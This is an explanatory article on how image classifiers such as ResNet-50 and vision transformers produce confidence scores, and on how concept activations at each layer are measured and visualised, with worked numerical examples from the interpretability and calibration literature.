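# What layer-by-layer concept activations show about an image classifier's confidence

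## What are a classifier's layers, and what is its confidence?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, along with a probability for that label. Almost all are now neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose constants, called weights, are learned from labelled examples. The network computes many intermediate numbers between the picture and the label, in successive steps called layers. Researchers can measure how strongly a property people have a word for, such as stripes or a wheel, is present in each layer's numbers (its concept activation), and can plot the results for a single prediction. This plot would be very useful if it showed how far to trust the prediction. Whether it does depends partly on which of several meanings of confidence one has in mind.

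### One photograph, two networks

A computer stores a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph of a dog as 150,528 numbers, with three per pixel for red, green and blue.

A convolutional network slides filters across this grid. A filter is a small window of weights, often 3 × 3 positions. At every position, the network multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. The result is a new grid, called a channel, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs and low values elsewhere. One such step, usually with many filters side by side, is a layer, though people also use the word for a block of several steps. The numbers a layer produces for one image are its activations. The second layer's filters slide over the first layer's channels rather than the pixels, so numbers deeper in the network depend on larger areas of the photograph.

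The usual example is ResNet-50, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, built for ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes and 1.28 million training images. It has 50 layers with weights: one at the start, 48 in sixteen blocks of three, and one at the end. Each block adds its result to its own input instead of replacing it. Without these shortcuts, a 34-layer network made more errors than an 18-layer one; with them, the deeper network won. The dog photograph goes through ResNet-50 like this:

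| Stage | Grid | Channels | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 112 × 112 | 64 | 802,816 |
| Blocks 1–3 | 56 × 56 | 256 | 802,816 |
| Blocks 4–7 | 28 × 28 | 512 | 401,408 |
| Blocks 8–13 | 14 × 14 | 1,024 | 200,704 |
| Blocks 14–16 | 7 × 7 | 2,048 | 100,352 |
| Average over the grid | 1 × 1 | 2,048 | 2,048 |

Through the layers, the grid gets coarser and the number of channels grows. The last average then removes position, leaving one number per channel for the whole photograph.

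The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) instead starts by cutting the image into square patches. An image of height H and width W gives HW/P² patches of side P, so 16-pixel patches divide the dog photograph into 196. The network turns each patch's pixels into a vector, called a token, and adds numbers that encode the patch's position. It also puts a class token in front, which belongs to no patch and comes to represent the whole image. The "Base" size has 12 layers, and each token is 768 numbers long. In each layer, self-attention gives every token a weighted mix of information from all the tokens, then a small network processes each token separately. The layer adds both results to the token's existing values.

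The activations of a vision transformer keep the same shape throughout, 197 tokens of 768 numbers each, while ResNet-50's change shape four times between the first convolution and the last block. Self-attention reaches across the whole image from the first layer on, so the token for a patch in the top left corner may soon carry information about the bottom right as well as its own patch.

Both networks end with a linear layer that turns a vector into a score for each class. In ResNet-50 the vector is the 2,048 averages, and in the transformer it is the final class token. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) writes these raw scores, called logits, as z = Wφ + b, where φ is the vector, W holds one row of weights per class, and b holds one constant per class. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and means little until it is compared with the others.

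### From logits to a probability

The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Class k, with logit z_k, gets the probability exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j). If there are only three classes, dog, wolf and cat, with logits 4, 2 and 1, the exponentials are 54.60, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 64.71. The probabilities are therefore 0.84 for dog, 0.11 for wolf and 0.04 for cat (they sum to 0.99 because of rounding).

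The largest of these, 0.84, is the classifier's confidence, which papers call the maximum softmax probability (MSP). It depends only on the gaps between logits, so adding 10 to all three doesn't change it. Widening the gaps to get logits of 8, 4 and 2 keeps the classes in the same order but raises the confidence to 0.98. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attributed the very high confidences that classifiers often produce to the exponential, which turns small additions to a logit into large changes in probability.

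The main alternative to confidence is predictive entropy, which uses all the probabilities instead of only the highest: U = −Σ p_k log p_k. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same share. For the dog photograph it is 0.52, using natural logarithms, compared with 1.10 for three equal probabilities. *Confidence–Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente, 2026) gives formulas for the lowest and highest entropy possible at a given confidence. Entropy is lowest when one other class has all the remaining probability, and highest when all the other classes share it equally. At a confidence of 0.84 with three classes, the formulas give a narrow range of 0.43 to 0.54. With 1,000 classes, the upper end rises to about 1.5. Entropy can therefore distinguish a dog prediction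 whose remaining probability is all on wolf from one whose remaining probability is spread across many classes, even when both have the same confidence.

How much this matters in practice depends on the classifier. In the ten-class experiment of *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of when to reject a classifier's predictions, the two scores ranked the test images almost identically, with a rank correlation of 1.000 to three decimal places.

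### High, calibrated, or well ranked

A confidence of 0.84 is easy to read from the classifier's output, and there are two ways to judge whether it is any good.

Calibration is the agreement between a classifier's stated confidence and the share of its predictions that are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each made with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Suppose 60 predictions have confidence 0.9 and 48 of them are correct (accuracy 0.8), while another 40 have confidence 0.6 and 26 are correct (accuracy 0.65). The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the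 ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The first group is overconfident and the second underconfident, but ECE does not record the direction of the gaps.

The direction has in fact changed over the years. Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer ResNet was markedly overconfident on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, while a five-layer network from the 1990s was well calibrated. Many people still take overconfidence for granted. But Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested newer designs on ImageNet and found them underconfident on ordinary images. One of these, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094; an older vision transformer was right less often, 81.8%, and had an ECE of only 0.038. Better accuracy did not bring better calibration. (The two papers also draw their bins differently, so one should not compare their ECE values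 too finely.)

Confidence can also be judged by ranking, that is, by whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. This is called failure detection, failure prediction or misclassification detection. Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025), in *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, define it with a threshold. The system accepts a prediction if its score is at or above the threshold and flags a possible failure otherwise. A good score lets the system flag many errors but few correct answers.

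Because users choose the threshold, researchers prefer a measure that does not depend on it. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose three right predictions have confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and two wrong ones have 0.80 and 0.55. The right prediction scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.60 against 0.80), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Assigning confidences at random would give 50% on average.

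A classifier can be well calibrated but rank its predictions poorly, or the reverse. If it gives every prediction a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding errors. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) illustrates the reverse case with two imaginary models that have identical labels. The second model's confidence is 0.9 plus a tenth of the true chance of being right, so a prediction with a 50% chance of being right gets a confidence of 0.95. This model is badly overconfident, but it ranks its predictions exactly as the first model does, so a higher threshold catches the same errors.

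The same paper concludes that rescaling a model's outputs to calibrate them leaves failure detection unchanged. This holds if the rescaling acts on the confidence itself, as in the toy example, but it is too strong if the rescaling acts on the logits of a classifier with many classes. The top probability depends on all the logits, so rescaling them can change which of two images has the higher confidence. In Nguyen and colleagues' own results, dividing the logits of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, by 1,000 lowered its AUROC on ImageNet from 79.4% to 70.5%. Rounding can also damage a ranking. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, logits of (20, 0, 0) and (25, 0, 0) both give a confidence of exactly 1, so the two images are tied. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) recommends 64-bit logits for this kind of work.

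On a sample of 1,000 images, the *ShiftGuard* classifier had an average confidence of 98.1% and an accuracy of 92.4%, so it was overconfident by nearly six percentage points. Its confidence still had an AUROC of 92.3% for distinguishing correct from incorrect predictions. Reporting only the average confidence would give quite a different impression of the classifier than reporting only the AUROC.

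### Familiar and unfamiliar images

A classifier whose only labels are dog, wolf and cat will return one of them even for a photograph of a teapot, because softmax divides a total of 1 among those three classes. Images of a kind the classifier was not trained on are called out-of-distribution (OOD), and the rest are called in-distribution.

*COOkeD* (2025), a paper on detecting OOD images, distinguishes semantic shift, where new classes appear, from covariate shift, where known classes look different because of lighting, style or image quality. The teapot is an example of semantic shift. A charcoal drawing of a dog is an example of covariate shift, and by the paper's convention it still counts as in-distribution, because "dog" is a correct answer that the classifier should find. Not all papers follow this convention, and one that reports results "under distribution shift" may mean blurred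 photographs of known classes. *COOkeD* also separates near-OOD images, which differ from the training images only in class, from far-OOD images, which look different as well. For the dog, wolf and cat classifier, a fox would be near-OOD and harder to detect than a satellite image, which would be far-OOD.

AUROC also measures OOD detection, with in-distribution images in place of correct predictions and OOD images in place of wrong ones. It is usually reported with FPR95, which *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) defines as the share of OOD images that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of in-distribution images pass. A lower FPR95 is better. If 95 of 100 in-distribution images have a confidence above 0.40, and so do 20 of 50 OOD images, the FPR95 is 40%.

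FPR95 is a much harsher measure than AUROC. In the comparison of OOD detectors in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), plain softmax confidence had an average AUROC of 81.6% over five sets of unfamiliar images, but its average FPR95 was 57.1%. This means that a threshold that kept 95% of the familiar images also let through, on average, more than half of the unfamiliar ones. On the hardest set it let through 74%. Failure detection has the same problem. With CLIP on ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues found that a threshold that accepted 95% of the right predictions also accepted 73% of the wrong ones.

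A classifier's confidence can be alarmingly high on inputs it can't classify correctly, even when it ranks them below most others. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. Real digits usually scored higher, so confidence separated them from noise with an AUROC of 90%. When the digit classifier misclassified images of the kind it was trained on, its average confidence was 86%. The same figure was 80% for a classifier trained on ten classes of small photographs.

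Shin and Kim give a geometric reason to think that a network's activations could hold information its confidence leaves out. In a vision transformer whose last vector has 768 numbers, a small change to that vector affects the top probability only to the extent that it points along one particular direction. Changes in the other 767 directions leave the confidence the same, to a first approximation. Those directions may still not be informative about errors, so Shin and Kim tested this by adding to the confidence a measure of how unusual the last vector was for its predicted class. Over 77 sets of corrupted, difficult or artistically rendered images, AUROC started between 83% and 85% on the three networks they tabulated and rose by less than one percentage point on each. The activations therefore hold some information about errors that the confidence leaves out, though Shin and Kim found little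 of it in the last layer with this method.

People look at a classifier's activations as well as its stated confidence because that confidence can be high on wrong answers. If a right and a wrong prediction both have a confidence of 0.95, no confidence threshold can separate them, but the activations that led to them may still differ.

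## How is a concept's activation measured at one layer?

The last block of ResNet-50 produces 100,352 numbers for one photograph, and none of them is labelled with a concept. To find out whether stripes are present at that layer, we need a rule that turns all these numbers into a single one, the concept activation of "stripes". Some rules are based on pictures that people have labelled, and others on recurring patterns in the activations that people name afterwards.

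### One channel, one label

The simplest rule treats a single channel as the concept. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) looked for such channels using Broden, a data set they assembled with labels for over a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to objects and their parts. For most of these concepts, the labels mark the exact pixels. For each channel, they found the threshold that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the data set. They then enlarged the channel's coarse grid to the size of the image, kept the region above the threshold, and compared it with the region labelled for each concept.

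The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one, with both counts summed over the data set. A channel with an IoU above 0.04 for a concept counts as a detector for it. If several concepts pass, the channel is labeled with the one that has the highest IoU. The concept activation for a new photograph is the channel's value at each position.

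An IoU threshold of 0.04 is low. Suppose a channel highlights 500 pixels, the label "wheel" covers 1,000, and 60 pixels are in both regions. The IoU is 60/1,440, or 0.042, so the channel counts as a wheel detector even though 88% of the pixels it highlights are outside the wheel. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), a critique of the method, notes that even the best examples Bau and colleagues show reach an IoU of only 0.30, and that only about a quarter of the labelled concepts match any channel. Bau and colleagues had already said that changing the threshold leaves the ranking of networks unchanged. That supports using the method to compare networks, but gives much less assurance that it can show whether a particular photograph contains a wheel.

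They also asked people to judge the names. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early eight-layer network, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names for channels that people could interpret, compared with 91% of names written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because a channel can't get the right name if it responds to something missing from Broden.

### Why single channels gave way to directions

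Many channels are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread gives the example of a neuron in Inception v1, an older image classifier, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. High activation in this neuron therefore doesn't show whether the image contains a cat or a car.

One possible cause of polysemantic channels is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose a layer has two channels, and a cat face produces the activations (1, 0), a tree (0, 1) and a car front (0.7, 0.7). A value of 0.7 in the first channel could come from a car or a faint cat, and telling them apart requires looking at both channels. But a channel can be polysemantic without superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. If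 the cat were (0.7, 0.7) and the car (0.7, −0.7), their directions would be at right angles and so would not interfere, but the first channel would still respond equally to both.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that most studies of superposition assume that concepts occur rarely and independently of each other. The independence assumption is a problem for photographs, where concepts such as wheels and cars tend to appear together.

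Single channels match concepts much better than random directions do, though carefully chosen directions seem to be better still. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, making each new channel a mixture of the old ones. The rotated layer held the same information, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) showed 481 people images that strongly activated either a single neuron or a learned direction in ResNet-50 and VGG16, another convolutional network. People recognised a common visual pattern more reliably for the learned directions, and the advantage grew in deeper layers.

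The question is less settled for language models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that certain neurons give as sparse a description of the computation as learned latents do. For image classifiers, Colin and colleagues' experiment is more direct evidence.

### A direction learned from examples

If a concept is a direction, one way to find it is to show the network examples. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) collect images of the concept, sometimes as few as 30 from a search engine, and a set of random images. They run both sets through the network up to the chosen layer and train a linear classifier to distinguish the two groups of activations. The classifier's boundary is the flat surface a · v + b = 0, where a is the layer's activations. The concept activation vector (CAV)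 is v, which is perpendicular to this surface and points towards the concept's side.

A photograph's score is the dot product of its activations with v. Suppose a layer has only three numbers and the vector for stripes is (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1. A photograph with activations (5, 2, 1) scores 0.6 × 5 + 0 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.8. Another, with activations (1, 7, 0.5), scores 0.6 + 0 + 0.4 = 1.0. The second photograph has larger activations overall, but its largest, 7, is multiplied by 0. If b is −2, the linear classifier labels the first photograph striped and the second not striped.

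The dot product also grows with the size of the activations, so doubling the first photograph's three activations would double its score to 7.6. To sort photographs by a concept, Kim and colleagues instead use cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors. This gives 0.69 for the first photograph and 0.14 for the second, and doubling the activations would not change either score.

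The main danger is that the procedure always returns a vector, even if the "concept" images are chosen at random. With 30 images on each side and 100,352 numbers per image, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups it is trained on. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random images, and keep a concept only if its effect on the class is consistent. Even for real concepts, the classifiers are typically 80–95% accurate, according to *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024).

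Nicolson and colleagues worry more about what the vector stands for. A vector labelled "striped" may also encode red if the two properties go together in the network's activations. It may stand for stripes on the left of the picture if that is where they were in the examples, because a convolutional layer has separate numbers for each position. The choice of random images also substantially changed what the vectors meant in a skin cancer classifier. When Kim and colleagues used a vector trained on pictures of CEOs to sort pictures of stripes, the top three were all pinstripes, probably because the vector had also picked up the CEOs' suits.

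### Concepts found by factorising

Collecting examples takes work and finds only the concepts someone thought to look for. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) starts from the activations instead. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) takes the images that the classifier assigns to a class, correctly or not, cuts crops from them, and runs the crops through the network up to a given layer. It then averages each channel's activations over the grid and puts the results in a table A, with a row for each crop and a column for each channel.

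NMF then approximates this table by a product of two smaller ones, A ≈ W Vᵀ, choosing W and V to make the sum of squared differences as small as possible while keeping every entry at zero or above. Each column of V is a concept vector. Each row of W says how much of each concept goes into one crop, so W holds the concept activations. (Papers disagree about the letters, and *CRAFT* uses U for these activations and W for the concept vectors.)

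For a new photograph, we keep V fixed and solve only for the concept activations. Suppose a layer has three channels, and NMF on pictures of dogs has produced two concept vectors, grass (2, 0, 1) and fur (0, 3, 1). If a photograph's channel activations are (4, 3, 3), they equal 2 × grass + 1 × fur, so its concept activations are 2 for grass and 1 for fur. A separate dot product with each vector would count all of the third channel towards both concepts, while NMF divides it between them.

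Because no entry is negative, concepts can only add to each other, which tends to produce parts that people recognise. Fel and colleagues tested this by showing people five crops, one of them from a different concept. Experts picked out the odd one 70% of the time and other people 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. The same restriction means the method needs non-negative activations. ResNet-50's blocks produce these because they end by setting negative numbers to zero, but a vision transformer's tokens generally include negative values.

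*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) compared NMF with two older methods on ten ImageNet classes. K-means clustering allows each image only one concept, while principal component analysis (PCA) allows any mixture, including negative amounts. At the last layer of ResNet-50, PCA had the lowest relative reconstruction error, 0.54, followed by NMF at 0.57 and K-means at 0.66. However, PCA's concepts changed the most when it was rerun on different images. NMF is a sensible compromise between accuracy and stability, but an error of 0.57 means that its concepts leave out much of the activation.

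The factorisation is also not unique. Halving every number in the grass vector and doubling its activation to 4 gives the same product, so the bars for grass and fur in a chart can't be compared until their vectors are on a common scale. Concept names can also be unreliable, because people choose them after looking at the crops that activate a concept most. When ResNet-50 mistook a picture of an astronaut on the Moon for a shovel, *CRAFT* identified "dirt" and "ski pants" as the two most influential concepts. The "ski pants" were part of a spacesuit, but the name described what the concept usually represented in shovel pictures, where people clear snow from their driveways.

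### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also rebuilds activations from a dictionary, but the dictionary is usually much larger and covers all classes at once. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard form. An encoder turns the activations x into a code z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder turns the code back into an approximation of the activations, x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec. The W's and b's are learned in training. Each entry of z is a latent, its value is the concept activation, and its column in W_dec is the concept vector. Olson and colleagues made the code 8, 16 or 32 times as long as the input, so a token of 768 numbers gets at least 6,144 latents.

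Training minimises the reconstruction loss, ‖x − x̂‖², which is the sum of squared differences between the activations x and their approximation x̂. With so many latents, this loss could be small even if the codes were not sparse. An L1 penalty encourages sparsity by adding λ times the sum of the latents' absolute values to the loss. A top-k rule instead enforces it by keeping the k largest latents and setting the rest to zero.

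The L1 penalty shrinks the latents it keeps. Suppose a latent's concept vector has length 1 and its best value without a penalty is 5. With λ = 0.8, the loss (5 − z)² + 0.8z is lowest at z = 4.6. A latent whose best value was 0.3 would go to zero. The top-k rule doesn't shrink anything, but it fixes the number of active latents in advance. If k is 32, no photograph, plain or cluttered, can have more than 32 active latents, so their count is a poor measure of how diffuse the pattern is. Under an L1 penalty, the count can vary freely from image to image.

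Some latents correspond to recognisable categories. Olson and colleagues trained SAEs on all 40 layers of DINOv2, a large vision transformer, and looked for latents that were active for almost exactly the classes in one wider category, such as whales or woodwind instruments. They found 479 among 491,520 latents, compared with 6 among the same number of random directions and none among the network's own 61,440 numbers. This is only about one latent in a thousand, but the test doesn't count latents that correspond to textures or parts.

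Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, are more sceptical. They trained SAEs in 27 combinations of design, network and data set. All of the SAEs reconstructed the activations well, explaining 89% to 99% of the variance. To test whether the latents were interpretable, the researchers had a language model describe a latent from captions of the image patches that activated it, then use the description to predict its activation on other patches. The average correlation between predicted and real activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Other common measures of interpretability mostly did not agree with this one or with each other.

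The top-k models scored lowest on this test, at 0.02 to 0.16, compared with 0.15 to 0.35 for the models with an L1 penalty. The top-k rule may not be the cause, because neither kind of model was very sparse. About a fifth of the latents were active in the top-k models and about half in the L1 models. A design that picks latents one at a time kept under 1% of them active and scored highest, at 0.28 to 0.43. Captions also lose visual detail, so a low score may partly reflect the captions. Good reconstruction is not evidence that a latent's label is correct.

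### Scores from CLIP

CLIP can score an image for any concept that one can put into words, without example images or a dictionary. It has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce vectors of the same length. To score a photograph for stripes, one encodes the photograph and a phrase such as "a striped pattern" and takes the cosine similarity of the two vectors.

These scores come from the final embedding of CLIP's image encoder, so they give one value per concept for the whole photograph and cannot show how the concept developed through the layers. They also measure only CLIP. If the classifier is a ResNet-50, a high CLIP score for stripes is evidence that the photograph contains stripes, but not that ResNet-50 represents them.

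### Active is not the same as important

All these methods measure whether a concept is present in a layer's activations, not whether the classifier uses it. Fel, Boutin and colleagues give the example of a St Bernard on a lawn, where grass may be needed to describe the activations but not to recognise the dog. Concept importance measures how the output changes when the concept's activation changes, and there are three common ways to compute it.

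Kim and colleagues measure how fast the logit of one class rises as the layer's activations, a, move in the concept's direction, v. This rate is the directional derivative S = ∇h(a) · v, where h is the rest of the network, from the layer's activations to the logit, and ∇h(a) is the rate at which the logit changes with each activation. Their method, testing with CAVs (TCAV), gives the share of a class's images for which S is positive. In *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset and GoogleNet model*, a tutorial for the software library Captum, the score for stripes on 50 zebra photographs was 0.98 or 1.00 at each of three layers.

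S is computed for a single photograph, and the TCAV score summarizes its sign across a class, so a tiny positive effect counts as much as a large one. The amount of the concept in a photograph affects S only through the network's curvature. If only the final linear layer follows the measured layer, S is the same for every photograph, and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

*CRAFT* uses Sobol indices, which come from sensitivity analysis. It multiplies each concept activation in W by its own random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the layer's activations, runs the rest of the network and records the output Y. The total Sobol index of concept i is E[Var(Y | M₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y), where M₋ᵢ is the set of random multipliers for all the other concepts. This is the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, when every multiplier except concept i's is held fixed. The index has no sign, so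 it does not show whether the concept raises or lowers the output.

Removal is the most direct test. One sets a concept's activation to zero, rebuilds the layer, and sees how far the logit drops.

The photograph made of 2 × grass + 1 × fur shows that a more active concept can matter less to the output. Suppose the layer feeds straight into a dog logit with weights (1, 2, −2). The photograph's activation vector is (4, 3, 3), so the logit is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 − 2 × 3 = 4. Removing the grass leaves (0, 3, 1), and the logit is still 6 − 2 = 4. Removing the fur instead leaves (4, 0, 2), and the logit falls to 4 − 4 = 0.

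| Concept | Activation | Change in dog logit per unit of activation | Total Sobol index | Drop in dog logit after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fur | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Grass is more active than fur but has no importance for the dog logit, because its vector raises the first and third channels, and the logit's weights on those two channels cancel out. Grass would still be more active if the concept vectors were rescaled to the same length, because its part of the activations has a length of 4.5, compared with 3.2 for fur.

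In a linear layer like this one, the drop after removing a concept equals the concept's activation times the derivative. Fel, Boutin and colleagues proved that, at the last layer, ranking concepts by this product gives the best possible result in tests that remove or add concepts one by one. Ranking by the derivative alone has no such guarantee, since it leaves out the activation.

Earlier in the network, the measures can disagree. Suppose two concepts each have activation 1 and the output is whichever is larger. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, so both seem unimportant. But their total Sobol indices are 0.6 each, because the random multipliers often weaken one concept enough for the other to matter. Both methods run the network on rebuilt activations, so neither tests anything the dictionary failed to capture.

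The choice of output matters too, especially for confidence. For the same photograph, the wolf logit has weights (0.5, 0, 0) and equals 2, while the cat logit equals 1 and doesn't depend on grass. Together with the dog logit of 4, these give the earlier confidence of 0.84 that the picture shows a dog. Removing the grass leaves the dog logit at 4 but lowers the wolf logit to 0, so the confidence rises to 0.94. Grass therefore has no importance for the dog logit, but its presence lowers the classifier's confidence.

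## How can the concepts behind one prediction be drawn layer by layer?

A concept activation describes one concept at one layer, but a prediction involves many concepts across many layers. Researchers have drawn these activations as grids, as heatmaps laid over the photograph, and as graphs that link one layer's concepts to the next. Every kind of picture leaves out some of the information, so the way researchers draw the activations affects what a viewer can conclude.

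### A grid of concepts and layers

The simplest picture is a grid with a row for each concept, a column for each layer, and colours showing how active each concept is at each layer. *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (2025) describes a method that trains a separate logistic regression for each concept at every layer, using images labelled for that concept. Logistic regression is a linear classifier that outputs a probability, so each cell can show a number between 0 and 1. The method then averages these probabilities over all the images of a class, but a picture of a single prediction would use the probabilities for that image alone.

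Such a grid might look like this for the dog photograph in ResNet-50. The numbers are invented, and a real grid would show values as shades of a colour.

| Concept | After block 3 | After block 7 | After block 13 | After block 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Grass | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Fur | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Floppy ear | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
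| Wheel | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The colour green is easy to detect in the early layers and then fades, while the floppy ear appears only after block 13. The fading could mean that the network has discarded the colour, or only that the colour has become harder for a linear classifier to detect. The grid doesn't show where in the image a concept appears, so a viewer can't tell whether "fur" is on the dog or on a rug behind it. It also doesn't show how important each concept was to the prediction.

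The vectors in a row share only a name. "Fur" after block 7, for example, comes from a different training run than "fur" after block 16. Whether 0.72 means as much in one column as in another depends on how the values are scaled. With sparse autoencoders there may be no rows at all, because latent 512 at one layer has no particular relation to latent 512 at the next.

### Pictures without names

Some older visualizations show a synthetic image for each activation vector instead of naming concepts. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) gives as one reason that words are often too coarse. GoogLeNet (also called Inception v1) has several floppy-ear detectors that respond to slightly different degrees of droopiness, and the grid above would put them all in one row. To make each synthetic image, a program starts with an arbitrary image and adjusts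 it until the network produces roughly the activation vector being visualized. Repeating this at every position of a layer gives a grid of small images for one photograph.

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, extended this to a million ImageNet photographs. They took the activations at one random position in each photograph, placed similar activations close together on a plane, divided the plane into cells, and drew a synthetic picture of the average activation in each cell. The atlases show sand and water, which both support the class "sandbar", as separate concepts in a middle layer of Inception v1 and as a single concept in a later layer.

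An atlas shows what a layer can represent, not what happened in one prediction. Concepts are also hard to follow from layer to layer, because the program lays out each atlas separately and puts similar concepts in unrelated places. Carter and colleagues tested their interpretations of the atlas by altering photographs. One cell seemed to respond both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's teeth and gums, so they pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the label changed to "great white shark". They tried ten such patches on 1,000 photographs each, and the label changed to the intended one about two times in five. This is limited evidence for their interpretations, but it is better than a plausible-looking picture alone.

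Researchers still make activation atlases. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) applies them to a vision transformer for tissue images, mostly at layer 14 of 24, because earlier layers mainly captured simple structures and later ones were more fragmented.

### Heatmaps for one concept at a time

In *Visual-TCAV*, De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) show where a concept appears in a photograph, which the grid leaves out. They average the activations for a set of example images of the concept, do the same for a set of random images, and subtract one average from the other. They then average the difference over all positions to get one weight per channel. To draw a concept map for a new photograph, they multiply each channel by its weight, sum the channels at each position, and set negative results to zero.

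Suppose a layer has two channels on a 2 × 2 grid. The first has 4 and 0 in the top row and 2 and 0 in the bottom row. The second has 0 and 2 in the top row and 2 and 6 in the bottom row. With weights of 1 and −0.5, the weighted sums are 4 and −1 in the top row and 1 and −3 in the bottom row. Setting the negative sums to 0 leaves a map with 4 in the top left and 1 in the bottom left, so the concept is mainly in the top left corner.

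A raw value of 4 means little by itself, so De Santis and colleagues set a scale from the example images. They summarise each example's map by its contraharmonic mean, the sum of the squared values divided by the sum of the values, which gives more weight to high values. The median over the concept examples becomes 1, and the median over the random images becomes 0. If these medians were 5 and 1, the top left corner of the photograph would score 0.75 and everything else 0. The photograph would show the concept fairly strongly compared with images chosen to illustrate it.

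A second number, the concept attribution, estimates how important the concept is to a class's logit. The method raises the layer's activations from zero to their actual values in 300 steps and adds up each activation's contribution to the logit across the steps. It then counts only the contributions from the concept's channels in the region where the map is active. The picture shows the map and the attribution at each of the network's last seven layers, for the three most probable classes.

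In these pictures, a "car" concept was hard to find in the earlier of the seven layers, while early maps of church pews were more detailed than late ones. Attribution usually grew towards the output, but across 200 photographs of golf balls, "dimples" and "spherical" could matter more at earlier layers than at the last. For an ox that a network had labelled "dalmatian", the "spotted" concept accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit. The other concepts' shares could still add up to half or more, because overlapping concepts can share the same attribution. The method also drops negative attributions when there are more than two classes, so the picture could not have shown a concept that counted against "dalmatian".

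De Santis and colleagues checked the attributions on networks whose behavior they could control through the training data. They trained five small networks on photographs of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, and varied the share of images tagged with a letter for their class from none to all. The attributions mostly matched how the networks behaved when tested on images with the wrong tags. The network trained with tags on every image classified anything without a "C" or a "T" as a zebra, whether or not it had a "Z", so the attribution of the "Z" tag was rightly close to zero. But a picture of active concepts cannot easily show that a prediction depends on concepts that are absent.

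*CRAFT* finds its concepts by factorising activations, but it averages each channel over the grid first, so it needs a different way to locate them. Fel and colleagues calculate how fast a concept's activation would change with each part of the photograph. The activation has no simple formula to differentiate, because it is the solution of an optimisation problem. However, certain equations must hold at the solution, and they must still hold after a small change to the image, which determines how much the activation changes. An ordinary heatmap method such as Grad-CAM, which weights each channel by its effect on a chosen output, can then use the concept's activation as that output.

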